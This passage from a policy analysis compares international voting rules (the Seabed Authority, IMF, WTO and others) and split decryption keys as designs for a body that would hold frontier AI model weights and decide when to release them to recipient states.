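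The GEF has rarely, if ever, needed a formal vote, so its record offers little evidence of how the double majority works in a serious dispute. The rule may have made consensus easier because each side knew it could not win alone. But donors also have power that the rule doesn't limit, since they decide every few years how much new money to give.

### Equal halves for coffee and climate

Other organisations give two opposing groups equal weight. The International Coffee Agreement gives exporting countries 1,000 votes and importing countries 1,000 votes, which each group divides among its members mainly by volume of trade. An important decision must pass separately in each group.

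The 1983 agreement also limited vetoes by single members. If one to three members on one side blocked a proposal, the council could vote again within 48 hours, and a third time within another 24 hours if no more than two members still blocked it. If only one member blocked it on the third vote, the proposal passed. A custodian could use this rule in its producers' chamber. A producer that alone opposed a release would have up to three days to find an ally, and without one the release would go ahead.

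The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, balances developed and developing countries by board seats instead of vote totals. Each group has 12 members. If consensus fails, a decision needs four fifths of the votes cast, and four members from either group can block it. Developed countries supply nearly all the money, so accepting equal seats is a concession. The arrangement did not keep the United States, which left the fund and gave up its board seat in January 2026.

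### Which group does a state belong to?

Separate majorities require a list of which members belong to each group, and the Authority has struggled to keep its lists up to date. Group B's members are supposed to come from the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining. In 1995, 18 states thought they might qualify and agreed among themselves on the top eight. The Authority's staff wrote to the states on the list again in November 2025, asking for new figures. By mid-June 2026 only three had replied, so the International Seabed Authority (2026) left the 1995 list unchanged. It still includes the United States, which is not a member of the Authority. South Korea was not among the top eight in 1995 but now holds one of Group B's four seats.

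For AI, a list from 1995 would be useless, and even one from two years ago might be unreliable. The custodian's staff could update a list of producers from their own records of deposits, but a list that depends on states volunteering information about themselves will probably become as outdated as the Authority's.

Many states fit several groups. On the Authority's lists, China, India and Cuba qualify as consumers, investors, exporters and developing states with special interests. Each state may represent only one group, and the groups nominate their own members. India sits with the investors, so its vote does not count in the developing states' chamber, and neither do the votes of China, Chile and South Africa. The one-group limit prevents a state from voting twice but leaves some tactical choice, since a state that wants to block decisions would prefer a chamber of four, where it needs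 two allies, to a chamber of 20, where it needs ten.

The Netherlands would have to choose which chamber of a custodian to join, since it supplies chip-making machines but relies on foreign models. France has companies that build capable models, so it could claim to be a small producer or a large recipient. If the members of a recipients' chamber decided whom to admit, they would have to guess whether France would defend their access or its own industry. Even the United States and China are potential recipients of each other's closed models. A charter should at least keep any state that has deposited a frontier model out of the recipients' chamber.

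Members of the same group sometimes share seats. The Netherlands will take France's place among the investors in 2028 and Germany's in 2029. The regions were promised 37 seats on a Council of 36, so all but Eastern Europe take turns giving one up, and the region that does so sends a representative who can speak but not vote. These deals let more states take part, but a recipient's ally might be absent in the year of a cut-off.

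### Chambers on a custodian's board

The effect of chambers would depend on how the charter defined a veto. Suppose the United States and China formed a producers' chamber of two. Under the Authority's ordinary rule, a release would fail if a majority of the chamber opposed it, which here means both members. The United States could not block the release of an American model unless China also voted no. If the charter instead required a majority of each chamber to vote in favour, either producer could block the release alone, because one vote out of two is not a majority. Recipients should therefore insist on the Authority's wording.

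Even then, the producers could stop a release together, and a third chamber would give them another way to block it. If four supply-chain states had their own chamber, the United States could block a release by persuading three of them to oppose it. This is a realistic danger, since the Netherlands and Japan both tightened export controls on chip-making machines in 2023 after American pressure. Supply-chain states should have votes but no chamber, like Norway and the United Kingdom on the Authority's Council.

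The danger would disappear if the board voted on whether to stop a release instead of whether to approve it, because the producers would then also need a majority in the recipients' chamber to stop it. The same requirement would protect recipients when the board voted on suspending one of them or withholding a model. Producers would object that the requirement could also force the release of a dangerous model. They could reasonably ask for a short delay while independent experts tested the model, provided that the release went ahead if the experts did not report in time.

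Deadlock over money is harder to solve. The 1994 Agreement puts the Authority's five largest contributors on a Finance Committee that must decide by consensus. The Council and Assembly base their budget decisions on the committee's recommendations, so one contributor can hold up the budget. A custodian with a similar committee would need a fallback budget even more than the IAEA does.

Both organisations make their rules hard to change. Amending the seabed rules takes consensus in the Council, and the Global Environment Facility's *Amendments to the Instrument* requires consensus in an Assembly of all participants. Consensus is workable for modest changes, and the Global Environment Facility (2023) put a set of them to its Assembly on this basis. But a consensus rule that stopped producers from removing a safeguard from the charter would also stop recipients from removing a flaw. The Authority's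 Council also proposes the candidates for Secretary-General, and the Assembly chooses among them. If the Council had to vote on that list, a single chamber could keep a candidate off it. A custodian could avoid this by letting any ten members nominate a candidate directly.

The Authority's record is mixed evidence on whether producers would join a custodian. Chambers brought nearly every industrial state into the Authority, including China and Russia, which suggests that a collective veto can reassure states with a lot to lose. The United States has not joined, despite having a reserved seat, and it can license miners without the Authority's permission. An American refusal would hurt a custodian much more, because the Authority still controls its members' access to the seabed, while a custodian without American models would have little that its recipients wanted.

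## Proposals for AI: investment-weighted votes and divided decryption keys

Several people have drafted voting rules for international AI bodies, although none of these bodies would be a custodian. The most detailed draft is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). It ties votes to investment, as Intelsat did, and gives the United States 52 percent. It also adds a safeguard that none of the older organisations has. The project would encrypt its AI models, and six of its nine founding states would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

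The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the project's work. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

### Nine founders and 52 percent

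Five of the founders already share intelligence with one another: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are supply-chain states: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves out Taiwan because including it might make China less willing to join later. Both could buy a share as ordinary members.

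| Who holds the equity | Percent | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| States in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Other members, who buy it in stages | 23 | Only if a state buys it |

A state outside the project is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. States in good standing can buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models and receive a share of the profits. Outside states that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. Recipients would therefore have to give up training frontier models, much as some early fuel-bank proposals would have required recipients to give up enriching uranium.

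The project would divide half of the reserved 10 percent equally among the states in good standing and half by population. If there were 150 such states, one with 1 percent of their combined population would get about 0.08 percent of the equity. Ethiopia has a similar share of the votes at the IMF.

Only states with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board. MacAskill expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1 percent of that is $10 billion. Few recipient states could afford a seat. At most 22 could buy one, because only 23 percent is for sale.

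### The founders could outvote everyone else

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which include releasing a model's weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The United States could also block any major decision, since the other members together have at most 48 percent of the votes. Any four founders could block one by headcount, however few votes they had. The four supply-chain states would be exactly enough, as would the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which together would have only 7.5 percent of the votes if the eight smaller founders had equal shares.

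The states in good standing could not block any decision with their 10 percent. Even if other states bought the whole 23 percent and voted with them, together they would have 33 percent, just short of the third needed to block a major decision. The nine founders have 67 percent, just over two thirds, so if they all agreed they could pass a major decision even if every other state opposed it.

### The draft treaty is weaker than the proposal

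The plain-English draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits his proposal's requirement that six founders agree. If states adopted the treaty as written, the four supply-chain states would lose their veto.

The treaty is also unclear about which equity carries votes. It ties votes to equity, which suggests that the reserved 10 percent carries votes. But it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, and states in good standing need not be members. Companies and individuals can buy equity but get no votes. If the two-thirds rule counts only equity that carries votes, every share without a vote raises the American percentage.

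| Equity that carries votes | Total | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All but the reserved 10 | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders' and reserved equity | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The last two rows describe the project before it has sold any equity, or after companies have bought everything on sale. In both cases the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. If the reserved equity has no votes, it could do so until other states had bought more than 11 of the 23 points. A treaty could easily prevent this by restoring the founders' headcount or by fixing the American share of votes instead of its share of equity.

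Decisions about good standing are also major decisions, so the default matters. If states have good standing until the board removes it, a third of the votes can block its removal, but if they must ask for it, the United States can refuse.

### Is 52 percent the price of American participation?

MacAskill defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility. The United States dominates AI, and he thinks that without an international project the most likely outcome is American domination, so a project in which other states can sometimes say no would be an improvement. He admits that his group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

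The argument is plausible for MacAskill's project, which would ask the United States to end private frontier training at home. A custodian would ask for much less, because producers would keep their models and deposit a copy. The United States has accepted 16.5 percent of the votes at the IMF and one vote in 35 at the IAEA, so recipients need not treat 52 percent as a minimum. However, a custodian would also offer the United States less than MacAskill's project, which would share the cost of training, secure the supply of chips and give its members a monopoly on AGI.

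He also writes that other states could put pressure on the United States by forming a coalition before talks begin, as the Europeans did over Intelsat, and threatening to withhold chip-making machines or close their markets to American AI. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but adds that they might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what happened. This gives a recipient reason to doubt the plan, since it may be feasible mainly because it constrains the United States so little.

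### Other AI bodies with stated votes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from the same concern with feasibility but proposes a different board. It describes a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development. At first, only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council, each with a veto. States with significant power or leverage over AI could join later, but the proposal favours a small council because fewer states would then have to agree on changes.

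A veto for both powers makes some sense in an agreement meant to stop both from racing ahead. On a custodian's board, though, it would let either producer block any release, and recipients would have no vote. The two proposals also differ on whether a feasible scheme must include China from the start, so feasibility alone does not determine who gets a seat.

China has founded an organisation with nearly the opposite rules, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 states, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

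All its members sit on a single Council. As Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains, two thirds of them must attend, and they decide by consensus if they can. Otherwise a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting. If all 34 of these signatories joined and voted, it would take 23 votes to pass a decision and 12 to block one. If only the minimum of 23 attended and all voted, those numbers would fall to 16 and 8.

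China would have one vote among 34, so it could not block a decision alone. But the organisation is based in Shanghai, and the United States is not among the signatories named so far. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation "needs a seat at the table". Recipients are members of this organisation, but a custodian with the same members could offer them only Chinese models.

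Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized states that would build its own models and guarantee its members access to them. They want an "agile" governance structure but do not specify seats or votes. They argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. That is a reason to prefer a mixed board, as long as withholding a model requires the board to vote for it.

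### How to split a key

MacAskill's second safeguard divides control of the encrypted weights among the founders, because somebody still has to hand over the model after a vote approves its release. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing. The weights are an enormous file, so it is simpler to encrypt them once and split the key, which is a long number.

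Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. The person splitting the key picks a second number at random, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Each state gets one point on the line.

| State | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 19 |

If States A and C compare their points, they find that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. It therefore starts at 11 − 4 = 7, which is the key. State A cannot work out the key alone, because lines with any starting value pass through its single point.

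To require *k* pieces, the method uses a curve with more terms:

*y* = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Any *k* points determine the curve. Real systems replace each result with its remainder after division by a large prime number, so that fewer than *k* pieces reveal nothing about the key.

To freeze the weights, states must withhold enough pieces to leave fewer than *k*, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them.

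| Rule | Pieces needed to open | Pieces needed to freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

One weakness is that somebody has to put the pieces together and could then keep the whole key. Another technique avoids this by having each holder use its own piece to do part of the decryption. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates it with three sites that jointly fitted a statistical model to lymphoma data. No site ever had the full key, and the results matched those from unencrypted data to within about two trillionths. But the method needed all three sites, so a custodian with the same rule would give every holder a veto.

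### Who could open MacAskill's weights?

Under his six-of-nine rule, 84 different groups of six founders could open the weights, and 28 of those groups do not include the United States. So even though the United States could veto a release on the board, six of its allies could break the rules and decrypt the model if they had a copy of the encrypted file.

The divided key would also limit the United States. If states adopted the draft treaty without the founders' headcount, the United States might approve a release alone with its majority of votes, but four founders could still block it by withholding their pieces of the key, which would restore the veto that the treaty omits.

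The United States might insist on a share of the decryption key that matched its share of the votes. The project could split the key into 12 pieces, require nine to decrypt the weights, and give four to the United States and one to each of the other eight founders. Decryption would then require the United States and at least five other founders.

A recipient without a piece of the decryption key cannot decrypt or freeze the weights. If the United States cut off such a recipient, six of the other eight founders would have to help it, so the United States would need only three of them to refuse. All eight are American allies, and several depend on the United States for their defence.

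Holding a few pieces of the decryption key would not help recipients much either. In MacAskill's project, a group that froze the weights could put pressure on every member, because they would all depend on the same locked model. A custodian's producers would still have their own copies, so a freeze would hurt only recipients. Recipients need the power to open the weights, but if they held enough pieces to do this alone, producers would fear that they would open them even if no cut-off had occurred.

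A custodian could instead give three pieces of the key to recipients, three to states with little stake in AI and three to independent officials, and require five pieces to open the weights. Any two groups could then open the weights together, but no group could do so alone. Producers would hold no pieces, so to block a release they would have to persuade five holders to withhold theirs. They might still manage this if the officials wanted careers in a producer state, so the custodian should choose the officials carefully.

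Any such key turns an automatic release back into something like a yes vote, because the weights stay locked until enough holders act. The charter could reduce this problem by requiring holders to supply their pieces within a few days after the staff find that a release condition has been met. A holder that refused could lose its piece when the custodian next replaced the key. Losing a piece would help only with later releases, so the custodian should set *k* low enough that the weights can be released even if several holders refuse.

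### Named approvers or a count of votes

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a similar choice for AI chips. A tamper-resistant security processor in each chip would enforce internationally agreed rules, such as safety requirements for training. Changing the rules would require new software digitally signed by several states.

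In one version, a small set of named approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign. In the other, a change needs *k* of *n* votes, and some states may have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie focus on approvers because they expect major states to demand a veto under either system. If a state lacked the votes to block a change, the others could use the rules against it, for example to "force a leading AI developer state to share their technology".

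A custodian would exist to share such technology, so producers would have even more reason to demand a veto there. Aarne and Petrie do see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since this could prevent a dangerous concentration of power. They think states might agree to such a rule if they did not know which states it would affect. The United States and China already know that a custodian's rules would affect them most. France or South Korea might be less sure how the rules would affect them, and could help recipients argue for a rule without vetoes.

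Requiring every approver's signature makes abuse difficult but slows agreement. Chip rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept, while a custodian could give a recipient a model only if the approver least willing to share agreed.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as a single approver. This would help recipients when the board wanted to suspend one of them or amend the charter, because they could refuse to sign. It would not help them obtain a release, which would still need the producers' signatures. The group would also need its own voting rule. If a simple majority could sign for the group, a producer would need to win over only that majority. If signing required unanimity, any member could block it, including the one facing suspension.

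Aarne and Petrie's treatment of expiry is more useful for a custodian. Each version of the chip rules would lapse after a period such as three months, and the chips would lock if nobody had approved a new one. An approver could then demand concessions by refusing to sign. To prevent this, they would let fewer approvers, perhaps a majority or even one, extend the existing rules. A custodian that ran models for recipients could similarly let a few members extend access and require a large majority to end it.

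They warn that with a low threshold, one approver might agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. A custodian could publish each extension and let a properly adopted decision to withhold a dangerous model override any extension.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also wants several parties to authorise any use of controls built into chips, so that no government or company has sole authority. He would give civil society groups formal seats in the oversight system, access to its records, and the right to challenge decisions before an independent body. He also proposes that regional organisations such as the African Union check compliance. In a custodian body, these organisations could hold pieces of the decryption key for recipients too small to guard their own.

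### What a key cannot do

Splitting a key controls only who can first open the weights. Once a recipient has decrypted them on its own machines, it can copy them, and changing the key does not remove that access. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which governments tried and failed to stop from spreading in the 1990s.

Specialised hardware can keep a model encrypted so that the people who operate the machine cannot read it. Gomes reports that most such systems still run on ordinary processors, and that the chips normally used for AI were about 12 times as fast as these in one set of tests. He considers the approach practical for smaller models but not yet for frontier ones.

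A key does not provide computing power either. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres with suitable chips in only 30 countries. Other countries may have private or government machines, but many recipients would have nowhere to run a frontier model. For them, an agreement to use machines in another recipient state might be more useful than a piece of the key.

A key cannot force a producer to deposit its newest model either. Abecassis and colleagues warn that states at the frontier can withhold their best capabilities. A custodian with a perfect key system might therefore end up guarding old models. Encryption also makes a deposit harder to check, because the staff cannot tell whether an encrypted file contains a working model. They would have to test the model before encrypting it, and might need to repeat this for every update.

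*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", which could give outsiders more influence over new models. Chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody can deploy the model without a key from a third party. That party could be a multilateral body in which several members must authorise a key. The proposal is meant to delay dangerous models, but a custodian could use the same system to demand a copy of a model before letting its producer deploy it at home.

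This would give the custodian leverage, but producers would have to accept chips that outsiders could keep locked, a much larger concession than handing over a copy of their weights. A state that insisted on 52 percent of the votes, or on a veto, would be unlikely to agree.

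## The voting rules compared on one hypothetical board

The boards described so far have between 18 and 41 members, and each divides its seats differently, so it is hard to tell how much of an outcome comes from the voting rule and how much from the membership. Applying several rules to one invented membership separates the two. The numbers below are not a forecast of who would join.

Suppose a custodian has 100 member states: three producers, five supply-chain states and 92 recipients. The producers and supply-chain states together are the eight suppliers. Each supplier has one of the board's 20 seats, and 12 of the recipients fill the rest.

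### Four ways to count the votes

On the weighted board, the producers have 40, 20 and 5 votes, each supply-chain state has 4, and each recipient has 1.25. A decision needs 85 of the 100 votes, the same share the IMF requires for its most important decisions. On the designated board, each of the 20 members has one vote and a decision needs 14. In an assembly of all 100 members, a decision needs 67. Under separate majorities, a decision by the 20-seat board needs the votes of five of the eight suppliers and seven of the 12 recipients.

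The table shows what happens when release needs a yes vote, and when it is automatic unless the board votes to stop it.

| Rule | Who can block a release that needs a yes vote | Who can stop an automatic release |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | Either large producer alone | The eight suppliers, without any recipient |
| Designated seats, equal votes | Any seven members | The eight suppliers and six recipients |
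| Assembly of all members | Any 34 members | The eight suppliers and 59 recipients |
| Separate majorities | Four suppliers, or six recipients | Five suppliers and seven recipients |

The weighted board is the worst for recipients under either default. The 12 recipients have 15 votes in total, which leaves the suppliers exactly the 85 they need. If the formula gave each recipient 1.3 votes instead of 1.25, the suppliers would have only 84.4, and the recipients could defeat an attempt to stop a release.

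But the eight suppliers would have to be unanimous. If the largest producer wanted to stop the release of its own model and the second-largest refused to help, the largest and the other 18 members would together have only 80 votes. The producers' rivalry could then protect a recipient, but not if they made a deal.

*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) gives another reason to distrust weighted votes. It finds that large economies can steer resources towards preferred partners in bodies where financial contributions buy voting power, but finds no evidence of such favouritism in more equal bodies such as the United Nations. The two kinds of body also do different work, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference.

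On the designated board, the recipients have 12 of the 14 votes needed to approve a release, so they must win over two suppliers. In the assembly, they could approve a release by themselves with 25 votes to spare, but only if enough of them attend. The rule requires 67 votes however many members are present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

Under separate majorities, the three producers need only one supply-chain state to block a release that requires a yes vote. They can't block it alone, because the five supply-chain states are a majority of the suppliers' group. If the producers had their own group, any two of them could block. Bräuninger, who compared likely decisions of the Seabed Authority's Council under different rules, found that separate chambers work better than a single vote when each contains a key group with distinct interests. Producers and supply-chain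 states have partly different interests, so combining them in one group makes it less effective at defending producers. Recipients should therefore prefer the combined group.

Another option is a double majority of members and weighted votes, like the Global Environment Facility's. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, trace this rule to a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia and recommend it for disputes between large and small states. On the hypothetical board, a decision would need 11 members and more than 50 of the 100 weighted votes. The two large producers could together block a release that needed a yes vote. To stop an automatic release, the suppliers would need only three recipients to vote with them, half as many as on the designated board.

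### Higher thresholds help only if release is automatic

According to *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014), a higher voting threshold makes decisions harder to reach but also makes it harder for a majority to exploit the minority. For a recipient waiting for a model, the effect of a higher threshold depends on what happens by default when a vote falls short. The table applies different thresholds to the designated board.

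| Votes needed, out of 20 | Members who can block a yes vote | Recipients the eight suppliers need to stop an automatic release |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 3 |
| 14 | 7 | 6 |
| 17 | 4 | 9 |
| 20 | 1 | 12 |

Raising the threshold from 14 votes to 17 would let the three producers and one ally block any release that needed a yes vote. If release were automatic unless the board voted to stop it, the same change would mean the producers needed three more recipients to vote with them. Negotiators should therefore decide whether release is automatic before they discuss the threshold.

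Posner and Sykes find every major voting system unsatisfactory because none both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest that quadratic voting could in theory solve this. Members buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A state could spend heavily on the few decisions it cared about most, such as a vote on whether to cut it off.

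Quadratic voting would suit an isolated recipient better than one facing a coalition. One state spending 100 credits gets ten votes, but four friendly states spending 25 each get 20 votes for the same total. A producer with several dependent allies could exploit this. Posner and Sykes themselves think the method may be too new or unusual for international organisations to adopt soon.

### Six recipients that depend on a producer

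The designated board looks safe for recipients as long as they vote independently. Suppose, though, that six of the 12 recipients rely on the largest producer for defence or chips and vote as it asks.

If release needs a yes vote, the producer and its six dependents have the seven votes needed to block it. If release is automatic, stopping it takes 14 votes, so the same seven states need all seven other suppliers to join them, including the rival producer.

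Under separate majorities, the release would go ahead, because the suppliers would need a seventh recipient. But this rule requires only five suppliers, so it protects recipients less when the suppliers disagree among themselves.

| Suppliers that want to stop the release | Recipients they need: designated board | Recipients they need: separate majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
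| 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | They can't stop it |

A charter could require both a minimum total and a minimum from each group, so that stopping a release took 14 votes, including at least five suppliers and seven recipients. Suppliers who wanted to stop a release would then need seven recipients to join them, or more if seven weren't enough to reach 14 votes. The Seabed Authority's rule for rejecting a mining plan works in much the same way. Applying both requirements to a vote to approve a release would be a mistake, because opponents could block the release by preventing either one from being met.

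The number of dependents on the board would also vary with how recipients got their seats. If the 92 recipients drew lots for their seats and 30 of them depended on the producer, the board would include at least six dependents about 15 percent of the time and at least seven about 5 percent of the time. With 46 dependents, those chances would rise to 62 and 38 percent. Elections might be worse than a lottery for the independent recipients, since a producer could campaign for recipients friendly to it.

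In the assembly, 46 dependents and all eight suppliers would together have only 54 of the 67 votes needed to stop a release. A custodian could combine this protection with the small board's speed by letting the board stop a release and requiring the assembly to confirm the decision within, say, five days. If too few states voted to confirm, the release would go ahead. Small states would need someone ready to vote at short notice.

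### The World Trade Organization's reversed vote

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a reversed vote to settle trade disputes. A panel of three experts, or five if the parties agree, writes a report on whether a member has broken the rules. Under GATT, the trade agreement that came before the WTO, members could adopt such a report only by consensus, so a dissatisfied party could block it (Palmeter and Mavroidis 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*).

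The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) reversed the default. Members must now adopt a report within 60 days of receiving it unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it. Since consensus means that no member present formally objects, the state that won the case can block the rejection by objecting.

Under the rule in the bottom row of the threshold table, all 20 members must vote to stop a release. This would protect a recipient with a seat on the board, but 80 of the 92 recipients would have no seat. At the WTO, every member can attend, and both parties to a dispute have the right to take part fully when the members consider the report on it. A custodian should give a recipient that has lost access the same right to take part, and perhaps a temporary vote.

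A WTO ruling still depends on the losing state to obey it. If the state doesn't, the winner can seek permission to suspend trade concessions worth as much as the harm it suffered. A custodian could enforce its decisions more easily, because it would already have the weights and could release them without the producer's help.

#### How one member can defeat a reversed vote

The weakness in the WTO's system is its appeals court, the Appellate Body. If a party appeals, WTO members can't adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. But appointing the court's seven members takes an ordinary consensus, and the United States has blocked new appointments. The court has had no members since late 2020, so a losing state can prevent the report's adoption by appealing.

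On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), this was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States again declined. It argues that the court created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not that complaint is justified, one member has disabled the system by blocking appointments, though it could not have overturned individual rulings by vote.

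A producer could do the same to a custodian by blocking the appointment of the official who decides whether a release condition has been met. On the designated board, if an appointment took 14 votes, any seven members could keep the post empty. The charter could let the outgoing official stay until a successor arrived, or pass the choice to the assembly after a month. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* argues that the WTO's General Council could lawfully appoint judges by majority vote. A custodian should write such a power into its charter to avoid a later dispute over whether it exists.

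Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals while the court is empty, but that helps only if both sides of a dispute have joined. A recipient could not rely on a similar arrangement, because the producer that had cut it off would have no reason to take part.

Filling the post does not guarantee a fair decision. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) argue that an organisation's staff shade their recommendations towards what powerful members want, and do so less when they have more expertise. They also find that members will join only if that expertise is limited. A custodian could therefore make its staff more independent by hiring people who can test models themselves, but a producer might then see less value in its votes and be less willing to join.

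### Could a reversed vote release a dangerous model?

Suppose a producer withdraws a model after discovering that it helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. Other states ask the custodian for it. All eight suppliers vote to stop the release, but on the designated board they also need votes from six recipients. Some recipients may distrust the evidence, especially if the producer keeps part of it secret. Others may believe it and still want a copy because they think they can handle the model safely.

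A board can correct a mistaken refusal the following week, but it can't take back weights that somebody has copied. This is a serious argument for requiring a yes vote. It is weaker if the custodian first runs the model on its own machines and keeps the original safeguards. That would roughly restore the access recipients had before the cut-off, and the custodian could still switch the model off. Handing over the weights goes further, because a recipient could remove the safeguards.

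Requiring a yes vote would also make it easy for a producer to disguise a cut-off as a safety measure. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order after reviewing national security concerns, but foreign governments had no way to check whether those concerns had justified the order.

#### A hold that expires

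A short safety hold could deal with both risks. The WTO allows a similar delay at the start of a dispute. A member accused of breaking the rules can object when another member first asks for a panel, but at the next meeting where the request comes up, the panel goes ahead unless every member agrees that it shouldn't. At the meeting of 24 November, the United States used this right to delay a panel requested by Brazil, though it could not veto the panel.

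A custodian could let any producer delay a release on these conditions:

- The producer gives written reasons and names a danger listed in the charter, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids.
- The hold lasts seven days, and each release can have only one, whoever asks for it.
- Three experts test the model. None of them comes from the producer state or the state requesting the release.
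- The hold ends early if the producer lets anybody at home use the model again.
- If the experts have not reported when the hold ends, the release goes ahead.

The limit of one hold per release is essential, because if each of the eight suppliers could ask for a separate week, together they could delay a release for almost two months. The charter would also have to prevent a producer from delaying the choice of experts. At the WTO, if the parties can't agree on a panel within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to choose it within another ten. A custodian would need to choose its experts within hours, probably from a list the members had approved in advance.

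If the experts confirmed the danger, the threshold for stopping the release could fall from 14 votes to 11. The eight suppliers would then need three recipients to vote with them instead of six. Recipients would keep some protection against a biased report, while a producer with good evidence would have a realistic chance of winning.

Under these rules, a hold on Fable 5 that began with the order of 12 June would have ended by 19 June, 11 days before the United States lifted its controls. The experts could have used that week to check Anthropic's finding that weaker models produced the same results. Mythos 5 would have been a harder case because it had fewer safeguards. If its hold had been allowed to run longer, the condition about domestic use would have ended it on 26 June. That day, the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning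 Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

The US government might reply that a few vetted firms are less risky than dozens of foreign states. That is reasonable, but then the custodian could release the model to organisations abroad that passed the same checks.

Seven days is too short for a thorough examination of an unfamiliar model. The staff could do most of the testing when the producer deposits the model, leaving the experts to examine only the new evidence. Even so, they might miss a danger that a more cautious board would have contained, and an automatic release would then spread it. Recipients that want a reversed vote have to accept some of this risk, which would fall on other states too. They could reduce it by agreeing that the custodian will run certain models only on its own machines and never hand over their weights.

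A recipient might also want to pause its request, for example because the producer had offered to restore access. WTO panels can suspend their work for up to 12 months, but only if the complaining member asks. Together, China and Türkiye recently asked WTO members to delay considering a report on electric vehicles. A custodian could allow such pauses as long as the recipient could resume its request at any time without starting over.

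### When do powerful states accept equal votes?

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, classified the original voting rules of 266 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 as unanimity, equal votes with majority decisions, or weighted votes. They then estimated how an organisation's purpose and founding membership affect the chance that it uses each rule.

Weighted voting is most likely where an organisation can't work without certain members. Its estimated probability is 76 percentage points higher for banks and funds, 30 points higher for organisations that deal with a commodity such as coffee, and only eight points higher when the founders include a major power. A large membership makes equal votes and majority decisions more likely, since a single unhappy member could block decisions if they had to be unanimous.

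A custodian would have many members but depend on a few states for its models, much as a bank depends on its largest shareholders. On this evidence, producers would probably demand weighted votes and have a good chance of getting them. However, the study includes only organisations that governments managed to create, so it can't show how often talks failed because a powerful state refused equal votes, or whether a bank's founders could have persuaded its contributors to accept less voting power. It also records only one voting rule for each organisation, although many have different rules for different decisions.

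Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) identifies two circumstances in which powerful states have accepted equal voting power. In the UN General Assembly, they made sure that resolutions would not bind them. In GATT, they were mostly joining a forum for negotiation, and they could easily leave. A more ambitious trade organisation planned at the same time was never created, which Forethought attributes to the lack of extra votes for Western powers.

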